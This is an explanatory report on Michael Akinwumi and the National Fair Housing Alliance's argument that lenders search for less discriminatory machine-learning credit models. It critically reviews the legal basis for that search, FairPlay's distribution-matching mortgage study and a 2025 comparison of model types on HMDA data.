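# Michael Akinwumi on the search for less discriminatory models in AI credit underwriting

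## Why Akinwumi says lenders must look for a fairer model

Michael Akinwumi is an applied mathematician and data scientist who leads AI work at the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation founded in 1988 that fights housing discrimination. His biography on the alliance's site, *Michael Akinwumi, PhD*, lists earlier machine-learning work in fintech, banking and insurance. Larsen (2026), in *The Fair Housing Question*, gave his title in August 2026 as Chief AI Officer. He also heads NFHA's Responsible AI Lab, a team of researchers and engineers that grew out of a lawsuit against Facebook, according to the alliance's page *Our Programs*. He argues that a lender using a machine-learning model to assess credit must look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a model that meets the lender's legitimate need with a smaller adverse effect on a protected group, such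 as Black applicants or women.

### From application to decision

An underwriting model gives each loan application a score, usually an estimate of the chance that the applicant will default. To build one, a lender collects records of what it knew about past borrowers when they applied, such as their income, debts and payment history, and whether they repaid. Software then fits a formula that relates those facts to repayment. The lender uses the formula to score new applications and approves those on the safe side of a cut-off it chooses. It can therefore change a group's approval rate by moving the cut-off, without changing the model.

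Two federal laws limit what lenders may do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender commits it by using race, or a close substitute for race (a proxy), as an input to the model. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, and it doesn't require proof of intent.

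Courts developed the test for disparate impact in employment cases, beginning with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice produces a disparity, for example that a lender's model rejects Black applicants far more often than White ones. The lender can then defend the model by showing a legitimate business reason for it. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative (LDA).

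Two measures are common in this field. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group, called the control group. If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of non-Hispanic White applicants, the AIR is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The AUC measures how well a model sorts risk. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ten bad loans and ten good ones make 100 pairs, and a model that orders 80 of those pairs correctly has an AUC of 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80.

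Much outside research on mortgages relies on HMDA data, the public records of applications that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. These records include the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income, the loan size and the lender's decision, but not credit scores or whether the borrower repaid. Nobody can therefore calculate the AUC of a model that predicts default from the public records alone.

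### The argument of the 2021 paper

Akinwumi first made the case for the search at length in *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators* (Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in December 2021. The other authors were Lisa Rice, who heads NFHA, Maureen Yap and Kareem Saleh. The paper discloses that Saleh and John Merrill run FairPlay, a company that sells fair lending compliance tools and has done paid advisory work for NFHA. Two of the five authors could therefore sell their product to lenders who accepted the argument, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

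The argument starts with the training data. For much of the twentieth century, US housing and credit policy excluded people by race, and mainstream banks still cluster in White neighbourhoods while payday lenders cluster in Black and Latino ones. Lenders also steered borrowers of colour with high credit scores into subprime mortgages, even though those borrowers qualified for better loans, and many of the mortgages failed. A model trained on these records will associate default with the borrower's characteristics, though the loan itself may have caused the default.

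Akinwumi and colleagues illustrate how this can reinforce itself. A woman lives in a segregated neighbourhood that is also a credit desert, so she borrows from the only lender nearby, a payday lender. She repays on time, but the lender doesn't report her payments to a credit bureau, so they don't help her score. Because her score is low, finance companies target her with expensive offers. She accepts one, and her score drops because of the type of credit she took. Although she paid what she owed, she is now less likely to qualify for a mainstream loan than when she started. The example is hypothetical, with no figures on how many borrowers it describes, but each step is an ordinary feature of credit reporting.

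The credit desert also helps explain why deleting race from the model doesn't solve the problem. At the time, many lenders checked for fairness by removing protected characteristics and then likely proxies. Akinwumi and colleagues call this a minimum, and add that some newer firms outside banking might not do even that. Living in a credit desert hurts a borrower's score and affects which kinds of lenders appear on her file. A lender can defend each of those variables as a predictor of default, but together they can still reproduce much of the racial gap. Akinwumi and colleagues therefore demand that lenders test the model's effect on each group at every stage of development, as well as checking its inputs.

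Akinwumi and his co-authors write that under disparate impact law, an entity "must adopt" an available less discriminatory alternative (LDA) that satisfies its legitimate needs. Responsible lenders therefore search for one when testing turns up a disparity, but others don't, and outsiders are badly placed to catch them. The straightforward ways to find an LDA require the trained model or a good part of the data behind it, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), and a rejected applicant has neither. Akinwumi and his co-authors conclude that lenders and the government examiners who can inspect them must do the searching, and they asked federal regulators to set that expectation.

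### Whether there is anything to find

All of this depends on a better model existing. If each lending problem had one correct model, any move towards equal approval rates would reduce accuracy, and a search would mostly measure that loss. The 2021 paper doesn't really address that possibility, but research on model multiplicity does. It finds that most prediction problems have several models with similar accuracy that differ in other ways, including their effects on groups.

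A small invented case shows how. Take 50 men and 50 women, and suppose 30 in each group would repay.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers it rejects | 10 women | 5 men, 5 women |
| Bad borrowers it approves | 10 men | 5 men, 5 women |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Men approved | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Women approved | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| AIR, women to men | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each model approves 60 people, 10 of whom default. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, and might use Model A without learning that Model B was possible.

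In practice, a fairer model is possible as long as the current one makes errors that another model could avoid or distribute differently. Black and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that developers already come close to finding such models when they try out different variables and settings. But they caution that the improvement may be small, because a model with few errors has few to redistribute. Nobody knows in advance which change will help most, and some searches will cost more than a firm can afford.

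The main real-world case is Upstart, a fintech lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic White applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's input variables, adjusted the training settings, and found several alternatives with less disparity whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and the two sides reached an impasse over what "performs as well" means. The process took most of two years, even with Upstart's cooperation.

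Sceptics also worry that a search with no natural end could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested the simplest kind of search, retraining the same type of model with different random choices, on public credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains had almost vanished before the tenth model. That should reassure a lender worried about cost, but a lender who wants further gains has to change something else, such as the variables, the training objective or the type of model. Akinwumi has co-authored experiments on the last two.

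### "Less" and "least"

In February 2022 NFHA published *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma, 2022), an auditing framework that includes the search for a fairer model as part of a wider audit. The framework, usually shortened to PPM, divides an audit into the three stages in its title. In the Purpose stage, before any modelling, auditors ask what problem the system is supposed to solve and for whose benefit, how the developers will measure fairness, and how any cut-off score affects fairness. They may conclude that nobody should build the system. In the Process stage they examine the team, the data, the model, its results and its known limits. In the Monitoring stage, once the model is in use, they check whether live applications still resemble the training data, whether fairness measures have changed since launch, and whether the system can withstand attacks on its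 data.

The LDA comes up in the Process stage. The summary refers to searches for "Less Discriminatory Alternatives", but the section on assessing models tells the auditor to request information showing that the chosen model is "the least discriminatory alternative (LDA) that meets the design objective".

A lender can show that it found a less discriminatory model by comparing two models. To show that it has the least discriminatory one, it would have to rule out every other model that could do the job, including those nobody has built. Black and colleagues think a developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, but that finding the least discriminatory one is difficult. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely quantitative definition of an LDA will work and that any usable one needs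 a standard of reasonableness. The framework doesn't set such a standard, a target AIR or a tolerable loss of accuracy. NFHA probably chose the word "least" deliberately, because it used it again in August 2026 in a letter to Representative Maxine Waters answering her *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026). In the letter, NFHA presents the demand for the least discriminatory model as a matter of compliance with ECOA and the Fair Housing Act.

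### Does a duty to adopt imply a duty to search?

The weakest part of the 2021 argument is its use of the word "available". A lender that refuses a better model someone has proposed is in obvious legal trouble, but it's much less clear that a lender breaks the law by failing to find a model no one has proposed.

Black and colleagues argue that failing to search for a less discriminatory model should count as a breach. They place the duty to search in the second step of the disparate impact test, where the defendant has to justify its practice as necessary. In their view, a model isn't necessary if the firm could have found an equally accurate and less harmful one with reasonable effort, so a firm that never looked can't show necessity. They have precedent for this. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there were "no acceptable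 alternative policies or practices" with less racial impact, and three other appeals courts had followed by 1974. Guidelines from four federal agencies in 1978 made a reasonable search for alternatives part of an employer's burden in validating a hiring test. As late as 2006, an appeals court treated showing a lack of alternatives as part of the employer's case. There is also a practical argument for the duty, since developers already build and compare many models and could include disparity in the comparison.

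Most courts, however, use a test that leaves it to the plaintiff to find the alternative. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court wrote that once the employer has justified its practice, "it remains open to the complaining party to show" a better one. Congress kept this rule for employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, an employer is liable if it "refuses to adopt" the alternative the plaintiff has demonstrated, which suggests that someone must offer the alternative first. The housing department's 2013 rule also put the burden on the plaintiff. In credit, the Federal Reserve proposed a comment in 1994 that would have required a lender to justify a scoring system "with no less discriminatory alternative available", but deleted it six months later after commenters objected to the standards of proof.

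The objection is more fundamental for ECOA, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes the position in its April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the statute doesn't allow disparate impact claims at all. The statute lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on elsewhere. The Court has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them. On the Bureau's reading, a lender outside the mortgage market would have no federal duty even to adopt an LDA. NFHA is challenging the rule in court and argues in its complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that this reading is contrary to fifty years of authority from Congress, regulators and judges.

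The best evidence for NFHA on that point is a 1976 Senate report, which said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. But the same passage specifically mentions borrowing those cases' "allocations of burdens of proof," and *Albemarle* left it to the plaintiff to show a less discriminatory alternative. The report therefore supports the claim that ECOA covers disparate impact more than the claim that it obliges lenders to search for alternatives.

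Supporters of a duty have tended to say that regulators should make it explicit. The Consumer Federation of America, in its *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), asked the Bureau to "clarify" that ECOA contains one, a request that would be unnecessary if the text were plain. Black and colleagues write that the law "should" impose it. Under existing legal authority, a duty to adopt a proven alternative is well grounded for mortgages. The argument for a duty to search before anyone complains is respectable, but courts have not settled it.

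Many lenders looked for LDAs anyway when a model failed their tests, according to interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). They mostly dropped one variable at a time and retrained, though a few built thousands of candidate models. Fear of lawsuits was a minor motive; one lawyer said the point was mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". This supports the 2021 paper's focus on examiners rather than private plaintiffs. Relying on examiners also made the practice vulnerable to a change in the agencies' position, which came in 2025 and 2026.

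## The FairPlay study: training a mortgage model to narrow racial gaps

In April 2024 NFHA and FairPlay published *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, which describes an experiment that changes what a mortgage model is trained to do. Merrill, Jones and colleagues asked whether standard machine-learning tools could produce fairer models without losing accuracy, and concluded that they could.

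Akinwumi is the last of the seven authors and the study's contact, but FairPlay's data scientists built the models. NFHA obtained and cleaned the data, set up the cloud computing, managed the project and reviewed the code using its own PPM framework. This means that FairPlay's partner and co-author reviewed its work.

FairPlay had a commercial interest in the study's result. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) speaker page *Kareem Saleh* describes FairPlay's tools for lenders as a way to "increase both fairness and profits". FairPlay's partnership with NFHA was in its second year by March 2023, according to Dodd Frank Update's *NFHA, tech company partner to improve fair lending* (2023). The 2024 study doesn't mention FairPlay's paid advisory work for NFHA, though it discloses funding from the Wells Fargo Foundation, the bank's charitable arm.

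### How distribution matching works

Developers can try to reduce a disparity before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the data, for example by giving some records more weight. During training, they can change the objective. After training, they can change the scores or reverse some decisions near the cut-off, though adjusting them differently by group would normally mean using an applicant's race in the decision. FairPlay's method, distribution matching, works during training.

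An ordinary model learns by adjusting its internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from what borrowers actually did. Distribution matching adds a penalty for each pair of groups:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × JS(Black, White) + λ₂ × JS(Hispanic, White) + …

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two groups' score distributions differ. Each λ sets how heavily that difference is weighted relative to accuracy, and setting every λ to zero gives the ordinary model. FairPlay simultaneously matched the score distributions of Black, Hispanic and Native American borrowers to that of White borrowers, and women's to men's.

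To calculate the divergence between distributions P and Q, first take their average, M = ½(P + Q). Then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all score bands of P × ln(P ÷ M). It is zero only when P and M are identical, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) lists this bound among the measure's practical advantages.

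Suppose 80% of the control group and 60% of the protected group score in a safe band, and everyone else scores in a risky one. The average of the two distributions is 70% safe and 30% risky, and the divergence is about 0.024. A lender that approves only the safe band has an AIR of 0.75. If training brings both groups to 75% safe, the divergence falls to zero and the AIR rises to 1.

When two groups have identical score distributions, the same share of each group scores above any cut-off, so the AIR is always 1. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) formally defines demographic parity as identical distributions across groups. Matching the groups' average scores isn't enough, as *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) points out. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group scores 30 and half scores 70, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 60 approves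 nobody in the first group and half of the second.

A well-known alternative is adversarial training, in which a second model predicts each borrower's group from the first model's output, and the first model learns to make those predictions less accurate. Training must find a saddle point, where one network's error is as low as possible and the other's is as high as possible. Merrill and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods can only approximate this point, have to slow down as they approach it, and can fail if one network dominates. Distribution matching measures the gap directly, so developers train only one model and minimise one quantity. They can include another group by adding a term to that quantity.

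The penalty also doesn't depend on whether an applicant repaid, so in principle the model can learn from declined applications too. These are sensible reasons to prefer the method, but FairPlay didn't train an adversarial model for comparison.

### The test on 3.2 million loans

NFHA obtained loan records from CoreLogic, a property-data company, already merged with HMDA data. The merged records included credit scores and repayment histories, which the public records lack, along with each borrower's self-reported race and sex. FairPlay used loans from 2010 to 2016 so that each had at least four years of repayment history. There were about 3.2 million loans nationally and 65,250 in the Los Angeles area. FairPlay trained on loans from 2010 to 2014 and tested the results on loans from 2015 and 2016.

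The models predicted whether a borrower would fall 60 days behind within 48 months of taking out the loan, but a table in the study defines the target as ever falling 60 days behind, which is a longer window for the older loans. The inputs included the credit score, the loan's size relative to the property's value, the borrower's debt relative to income, the property type and the channel through which the lender got the loan. FairPlay built linear networks, which add up weighted inputs, and non-linear ones with a hidden layer of 256 nodes, which can also pick up interactions between inputs. It ran 100 trials in each of eight configurations, searching for the best balance between accuracy and the penalties.

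The data contained only loans that lenders had already made, so it included no real rejections. FairPlay simulated rejections by treating the best-scoring five-sixths of borrowers as approved and the rest as declined.

| Model | AUC, ordinary | AUC, matched | AIR, ordinary | AIR, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, linear | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| National, non-linear | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
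| Los Angeles, linear | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Los Angeles, non-linear | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The study's headline figure, a 13% improvement for Black applicants, is the national non-linear result, since 0.85 is 13% higher than 0.75. The results table gives one AIR for each model and doesn't break it down by group.

Consider a hypothetical lender with 900 control-group applicants, 100 protected-group applicants and enough money for 833 loans. At an AIR of 0.75, it approves about 769 control applicants and 64 protected ones. At 0.85, it approves about 761 and 72. Because the protected group is smaller, those eight additional loans raise its approval rate from 64% to 72%, while the control group's rate falls by less than one percentage point. The simulation fixes the number of approvals, so any gain for one group comes from the other. A real lender could make more loans instead.

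### Did accuracy really stay the same?

FairPlay rounded every AUC and AIR to the nearest 0.05. An ordinary model with an AUC of 0.82 and a matched model with an AUC of 0.78 would both appear in the table as 0.80, although the second ranks four more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. With this rounding, the 13% gain in AIR could be anything from about 6% to about 21%, and the smaller gain for the national linear model could be close to zero.

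The way FairPlay chose its models makes this worse. According to one passage, it rounded the models' AUCs and, among those tied for the highest, picked the model with the best AIR. The study's plots show that, past a certain point, fairer models are less accurate, so the fairest model in a wide band of AUCs tends to be near the bottom of the band.

But elsewhere, Merrill and colleagues say they considered only models within 0.01 of the best AUC, and that many fairer models matched the ordinary ones to two decimal places. If that describes the models in the table, the loss of accuracy was very small. Publishing unrounded figures would show how large it was.

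FairPlay also chose the winning models using the same 2015–2016 loans on which it reported their results. The best of 100 trials on a test set will usually do a little better on that set than on new data. This shouldn't matter much with millions of loans, but it could matter in Los Angeles, where the sample is far smaller.

Even an identical AUC wouldn't show that a lender's losses stayed the same. AUC covers the whole range of scores, while losses depend on which borrowers fall on each side of one cut-off. The study doesn't report how many approved borrowers defaulted under each model, and it doesn't estimate profits. Yet in the National Fair Housing Alliance's press release *New Report Outlines Method for Improving Mortgage Fairness* (2024), Saleh said that approval rates for Black and Hispanic homebuyers could rise by 5–13% "with no corresponding increase in risk". Akinwumi said in the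 same release that the study showed a way to reduce disparity without undercutting accuracy or profitability. The release also claimed that such techniques can "eliminate bias", although the best AIR in the study was 0.85.

The lack of rejected applicants in the data is a more serious problem. The simulation only re-screens people who had already passed some lender's checks, so it can't identify anyone whom a lender turned away but the new model would have accepted. The starting AIR of 0.75 is also not an estimate of the gap in the real market. FairPlay's *The State of U.S. Mortgage Fairness*, which uses application data, reports that lenders approved Black homebuyers at 78% of the White rate in 2020.

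*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which links HMDA data to Freddie Mac loans to study differences between men and women, also has no repayment outcomes for rejected applicants.

About one HMDA record in 12 appeared more than once in the merged data because it matched several CoreLogic loans. Some loans also matched several HMDA records. FairPlay couldn't work out how to weight the duplicates. A wrong match can attach one borrower's race to another borrower's repayment history, which blurs the differences the study was trying to measure. Merging of this kind is difficult in general. *Credit Scores* (2024) found an HMDA match for only 43% of the mortgages in its credit bureau data.

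The models also lacked the income, employment and detailed payment history that a lender would have, and the debt-to-income ratio was missing for 59% of loans. A lender with fuller data might find a better or worse trade-off. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, call their findings preliminary and recommend repeating the study with declined applications and richer data. Nobody appears to have published such a replication.

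The nearest thing to a check is a study of a different market, Alcarva's *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), which tested other debiasing methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Under an interpretable baseline model, a marginalised group's approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants. Under a more accurate neural network, the ratio was only 0.58. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial training reached 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. These figures suggest that a large improvement in the ratio can come with a small loss of accuracy, but they don't support the claim that it comes with none.

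### The pricing results

FairPlay also trained models to predict the interest rate on each loan. It measured disparity by the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two groups' average predicted rates divided by the pooled standard deviation of those rates, a measure of how widely they vary. An SMD of zero means the two groups have the same average predicted rate.

The study overstates the improvements because it divides each change by the new value instead of the old one. The last column corrects this.

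| Model | SMD, ordinary | SMD, matched | Reported reduction | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, linear | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 33% |
| National, non-linear | 0.45 | 0.35 | 29% | 22% |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.55 | 0.40 | 38% | 27% |
| Los Angeles, non-linear | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |

The headline claim of reductions "upwards of 20 percent" still holds in three of the four cases after the correction. Prediction error stayed the same in three cases and fell from 0.40 to 0.35 in the national non-linear one. The study reports this 12.5% drop as 14%.

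These results still deserve less weight than the underwriting results. Merrill and colleagues call the pricing models' accuracy "unexceptional" and note that the models did not include the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, which lenders commonly use to set mortgage rates. Also, a model counts as accurate here if it reproduces the prices lenders charged in the past. If some of those prices were discriminatory, a fairer model ought to predict them less well.

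### Should approval rates be equal?

Distribution matching aims for equal approval rates, which some scholars think is the wrong aim when groups differ in default risk. Suppose 90 of 100 control applicants would repay, compared with 80 of 100 protected applicants. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, giving an AIR of 80 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.89. To raise the AIR to 1, the lender would have to approve protected applicants who would default, reject control applicants who would repay, or both.

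In *The Arity of Disparity*, Caro and Nelson (2024) show how equal approval rates can hide unfair treatment. They imagine a scoring tool that lacks data on many protected applicants and decides those cases with a coin flip weighted to give both groups the same approval rate. The AIR is perfect, but reliable borrowers in one group depend on luck. Caro and Nelson also note that ECOA's stated purpose is to make credit equally available to "credit-worthy" customers, which isn't the same as approving equal shares of each group.

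They propose a limit that takes account of both problems:

α × gap in approval rates + β × gap in error rates ≤ A + γ × overall performance

A regulator would choose the weights α, β and γ and the base allowance A. A model with a wider approval gap could then pass if it was better at telling good borrowers from bad ones within the protected group. Applying the test requires an estimate of how rejected applicants would have repaid. Caro and Nelson suggest using those applicants' other debts, loans they obtained from competitors, or small trials in which lenders approve some rejected applicants at random. The same methods could address the largest omission in the FairPlay data.

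Akinwumi answers the objection by arguing that measured risk isn't the same as true risk. He and his co-authors argued in 2021 that past defaults partly reflect bad loans that lenders steered borrowers of colour into. If so, some of the gap in predicted default comes from flawed data, and narrowing it makes the model more accurate about the borrowers themselves. But the study doesn't estimate how much of the gap comes from steering. The argument is also weaker for the repayment records the study used, because lenders made those loans after the subprime crash, though the borrowers' credit scores may still have reflected earlier lending.

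Noise in credit records is a separate problem. Caro and Nelson, citing Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), write that credit scores are less informative for racial and ethnic minorities, mainly because their credit histories are shorter or thinner. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but predicting which people with thin files will repay requires better data, which matching distributions doesn't provide.

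*Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2025) applied six common definitions of fairness to the same market and reached markedly different conclusions about how fair it is, depending on the definition. In the FairPlay study, the objection applies mainly to fully equalizing approval rates. The best model reached an AIR of 0.85, short of parity, so if its accuracy held up as reported, a lender could adopt it without believing that approval rates should be equal.

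### Using race in training but not in scoring

Distribution matching needs the race and sex of borrowers in the training data to calculate its penalties. The finished model scores new applicants without using either, from the same kinds of financial and property information as before, and two people with identical files get identical scores.

It was unclear whether this was lawful when Akinwumi and his co-authors wrote about it in 2021. They saw a strong policy case for allowing protected-class data in training when it improves outcomes for disadvantaged groups, but acknowledged that regulators had given no guidance, and they asked for some. An opponent could argue that choosing a model's weights because of their effect on racial groups is indirect disparate treatment. That risk has grown as federal policy has shifted. The CFPB has withdrawn a 2020 advisory on special credit programmes for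 underserved communities, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

Merrill and colleagues describe the best matched model as only a small change from the ordinary one, because both rely mainly on the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. In the national non-linear model, however, the estimated influence of those two inputs fell from 78% to 65%. The influence of a marker for wholesale loans rose from 0.9% to 6.4%, and the influence of the number of housing units in the property rose from almost nothing to 4.2%. Both may be legitimate predictors of default, but if they gained influence because they help the model distinguish racial groups, they begin to resemble the proxies that lenders are supposed to remove. FairPlay didn't report a test for this.

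The law prohibits putting race directly into the scoring model, even though doing so might help some borrowers. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, found that risk estimates that accounted for race and sex would have eliminated the price gaps between equally creditworthy groups, because a model without those characteristics can misjudge a whole group's risk.

Lenders outside the mortgage market have a more basic problem because they usually don't know an applicant's race. Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, generally prohibits them from asking, though mortgage lenders may. Many estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname with that of the applicant's neighbourhood. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and a Black person is three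 times as likely as a White person to live in a particular neighbourhood, BISG estimates a 75% chance that an applicant with that surname who lives there is Black.

Merrill and colleagues say that distribution matching can work with such probabilities, whereas many other methods must assign each person to a single group. They didn't test this, since their data included self-reported race. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that when researchers know race only through proxies, the data may be consistent with a range of possible disparities, and the range widens as the proxies become less informative. In its mortgage example, location revealed more about race than income did, and adding income to location barely helped. A credit card or car lender using distribution matching would therefore be unable to measure exactly the gap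 it was trying to close.

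## Comparing types of model on 2021 mortgage data

The FairPlay experiment needed engineers who could rewrite a model's training objective. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose a search that a lender without such engineers could run. They call it a horizontal search: the lender trains several standard types of model, compares their effects on protected groups, and picks a type before refining anything. A vertical search adjusts the settings of one type of model.

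Hana Samad, Akinwumi and Christoph Mügge-Durum wrote the paper at NFHA's Responsible AI Lab, with Jameel Khan, also of NFHA, and Emmanuel Ogundimu of Durham University. In a poster version, also titled *Selecting For Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, they thank Wells Fargo for supporting the research.

Samad and colleagues argue for the horizontal search mostly on the grounds that it takes fewer resources, since developers already compare types of model for accuracy early in a project. Vertical searches can demand more computing power and expertise than a small lender has. They cite Upstart's experience as a reason to want something quicker, and suggest the horizontal search as a minimum for small lenders and a first step for everyone else. The argument is plausible, but they don't report the time or cost of either kind of search.

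### Plotting two aims against each other

The 2025 paper uses a method that Lee and Floridi devised in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (2020). They argue that a lender should compare a model with the other models available, because asking whether it passes a fairness test teaches the lender little. The lender picks two aims, measures every model against both, and plots each model as a point on a chart, and someone then has to choose a point and defend the choice.

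Lee and Floridi tried this on HMDA data from 2011. Samad and colleagues repeated it on data from 2021, with the same five types of model:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.
- K-nearest neighbours (KNN) finds the five most similar past applications and takes a majority vote.
- A classification tree (CART) sorts applications through a series of yes-or-no questions.
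- Naive Bayes treats each input as a separate piece of evidence and combines them.
- A random forest builds many trees on random samples of the data and lets them vote.

Each model predicted whether a lender had approved or denied an application. The inputs included income, the size, type and purpose of the loan, and facts about the neighbourhood. They didn't include the debt-to-income or loan-to-value ratios, which HMDA data have covered since 2018. Samad and colleagues used Lee and Floridi's method of sampling 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied applications, so random guessing would be right half the time.

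They then imagined a single lender with $1 billion to lend. It ranks applications by their predicted chance of repayment and approves them from the top until the money runs out. The chart's vertical axis shows the expected value of those loans, which both papers use as a measure of financial inclusion. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of Black applicants whom the model denies. Samad and colleagues ran each model with and without race as an input, so the chart has ten points.

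### What the comparison found

Without race or other demographic inputs, random forest was the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%. Logistic regression and KNN also did relatively well. CART varied more from run to run, and naive Bayes was the least accurate.

Random forest without race also had the highest expected loan value on the chart, but its denial rate for Black applicants was higher. Naive Bayes with race had the lowest denial rate but a somewhat lower expected loan value. CART and KNN with race were in between. Samad and colleagues conclude that no type is best for every lender, and that a lender seeking a balance might use CART, KNN or random forest, three of the five types compared.

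The comparison shows a trade-off between accuracy and denial rates more clearly than it shows an LDA. The most accurate type of model had a high denial rate for Black applicants, and the type with the lowest denial rate was the least accurate. An LDA has to meet the lender's need as well as the current model does, but the paper sets no test for when two models perform equally well.

The horizontal axis also leaves out White applicants. Suppose one model denies 60% of Black applicants and 30% of White ones, while another denies 65% and 50%. The first looks better on the chart, but its AIR is 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57, while the second's is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Samad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the AIR because they wanted to keep their results comparable with Lee and Floridi's.

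### Why the fairness measures disagree

Samad and colleagues also calculated six standard measures of the gap between Black and non-Hispanic White applicants. The table shows four of them, in percentage points, plus a column calculated with the paper's own formula for equal odds.

| Model | Equal opportunity | False positive balance | Equal odds, as published | Equal odds, by the formula | Predictive parity |
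|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| KNN | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 19 |
| CART | 11 | 17 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 14 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 24 | 33.5 | 3 |

The formula averages the gaps in the false positive and true positive rates. The published column repeats the equal opportunity figures instead, so it understates the random forest's gap by almost ten points.

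Random forest is by far the worst model on false positive balance but by far the best on predictive parity. In this paper, "positive" means denied, so a false positive is an applicant whom the lender approved but the model would deny. Predictive parity compares how often the model's denials match the lender's in each group.

When lenders deny the two groups at different rates, a model whose denials are only sometimes right can't have equal false positive rates, equal true positive rates (the share of real denials it catches) and predictive parity all at once. In Lee and Floridi's 2011 sample, lenders denied 71% of Black applicants and 48% of White ones. A model that caught 70% of real denials and wrongly denied 30% of approved applicants in both groups would be right in 85% of its denials of Black applicants and 68% of its denials of White ones. That 17-point gap in predictive parity comes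 entirely from the difference in denial rates, and is close to the 18-point gap for logistic regression.

To close the gap through wrongful denials alone, the model would have to deny about 80% of the Black applicants whom lenders had approved, compared with 30% of the White ones. Random forest's figures fit that pattern, so its 43-point gap probably means that it wrongly denied many more Black applicants.

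Samad and colleagues read the gap the other way, as a disadvantage for White applicants. They note that random forest nevertheless denied Black applicants at a high rate, and take this as evidence that fairness metrics can hide real outcomes. A simpler explanation is that they mixed up two meanings of "positive". Their written definitions of equal opportunity and false positive balance only make sense if "positive" means approved, but in their models it means denied. They also published the gaps without minus signs, so readers can't check the direction.

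A second set of results does support their broader warning about metrics. Logistic regression's false positive gap was 10 points between White and Black applicants, but zero between White applicants and people of colour as a whole. A lender that tested only the combined group would have missed the gap for Black applicants.

### Denials are not defaults

HMDA data don't record repayment, so both papers assume that every approved borrower repaid and every rejected applicant would have defaulted. "Accuracy" in these studies therefore means agreement with lenders' past decisions. If a lender unfairly rejected someone, a model that approves that person loses accuracy.

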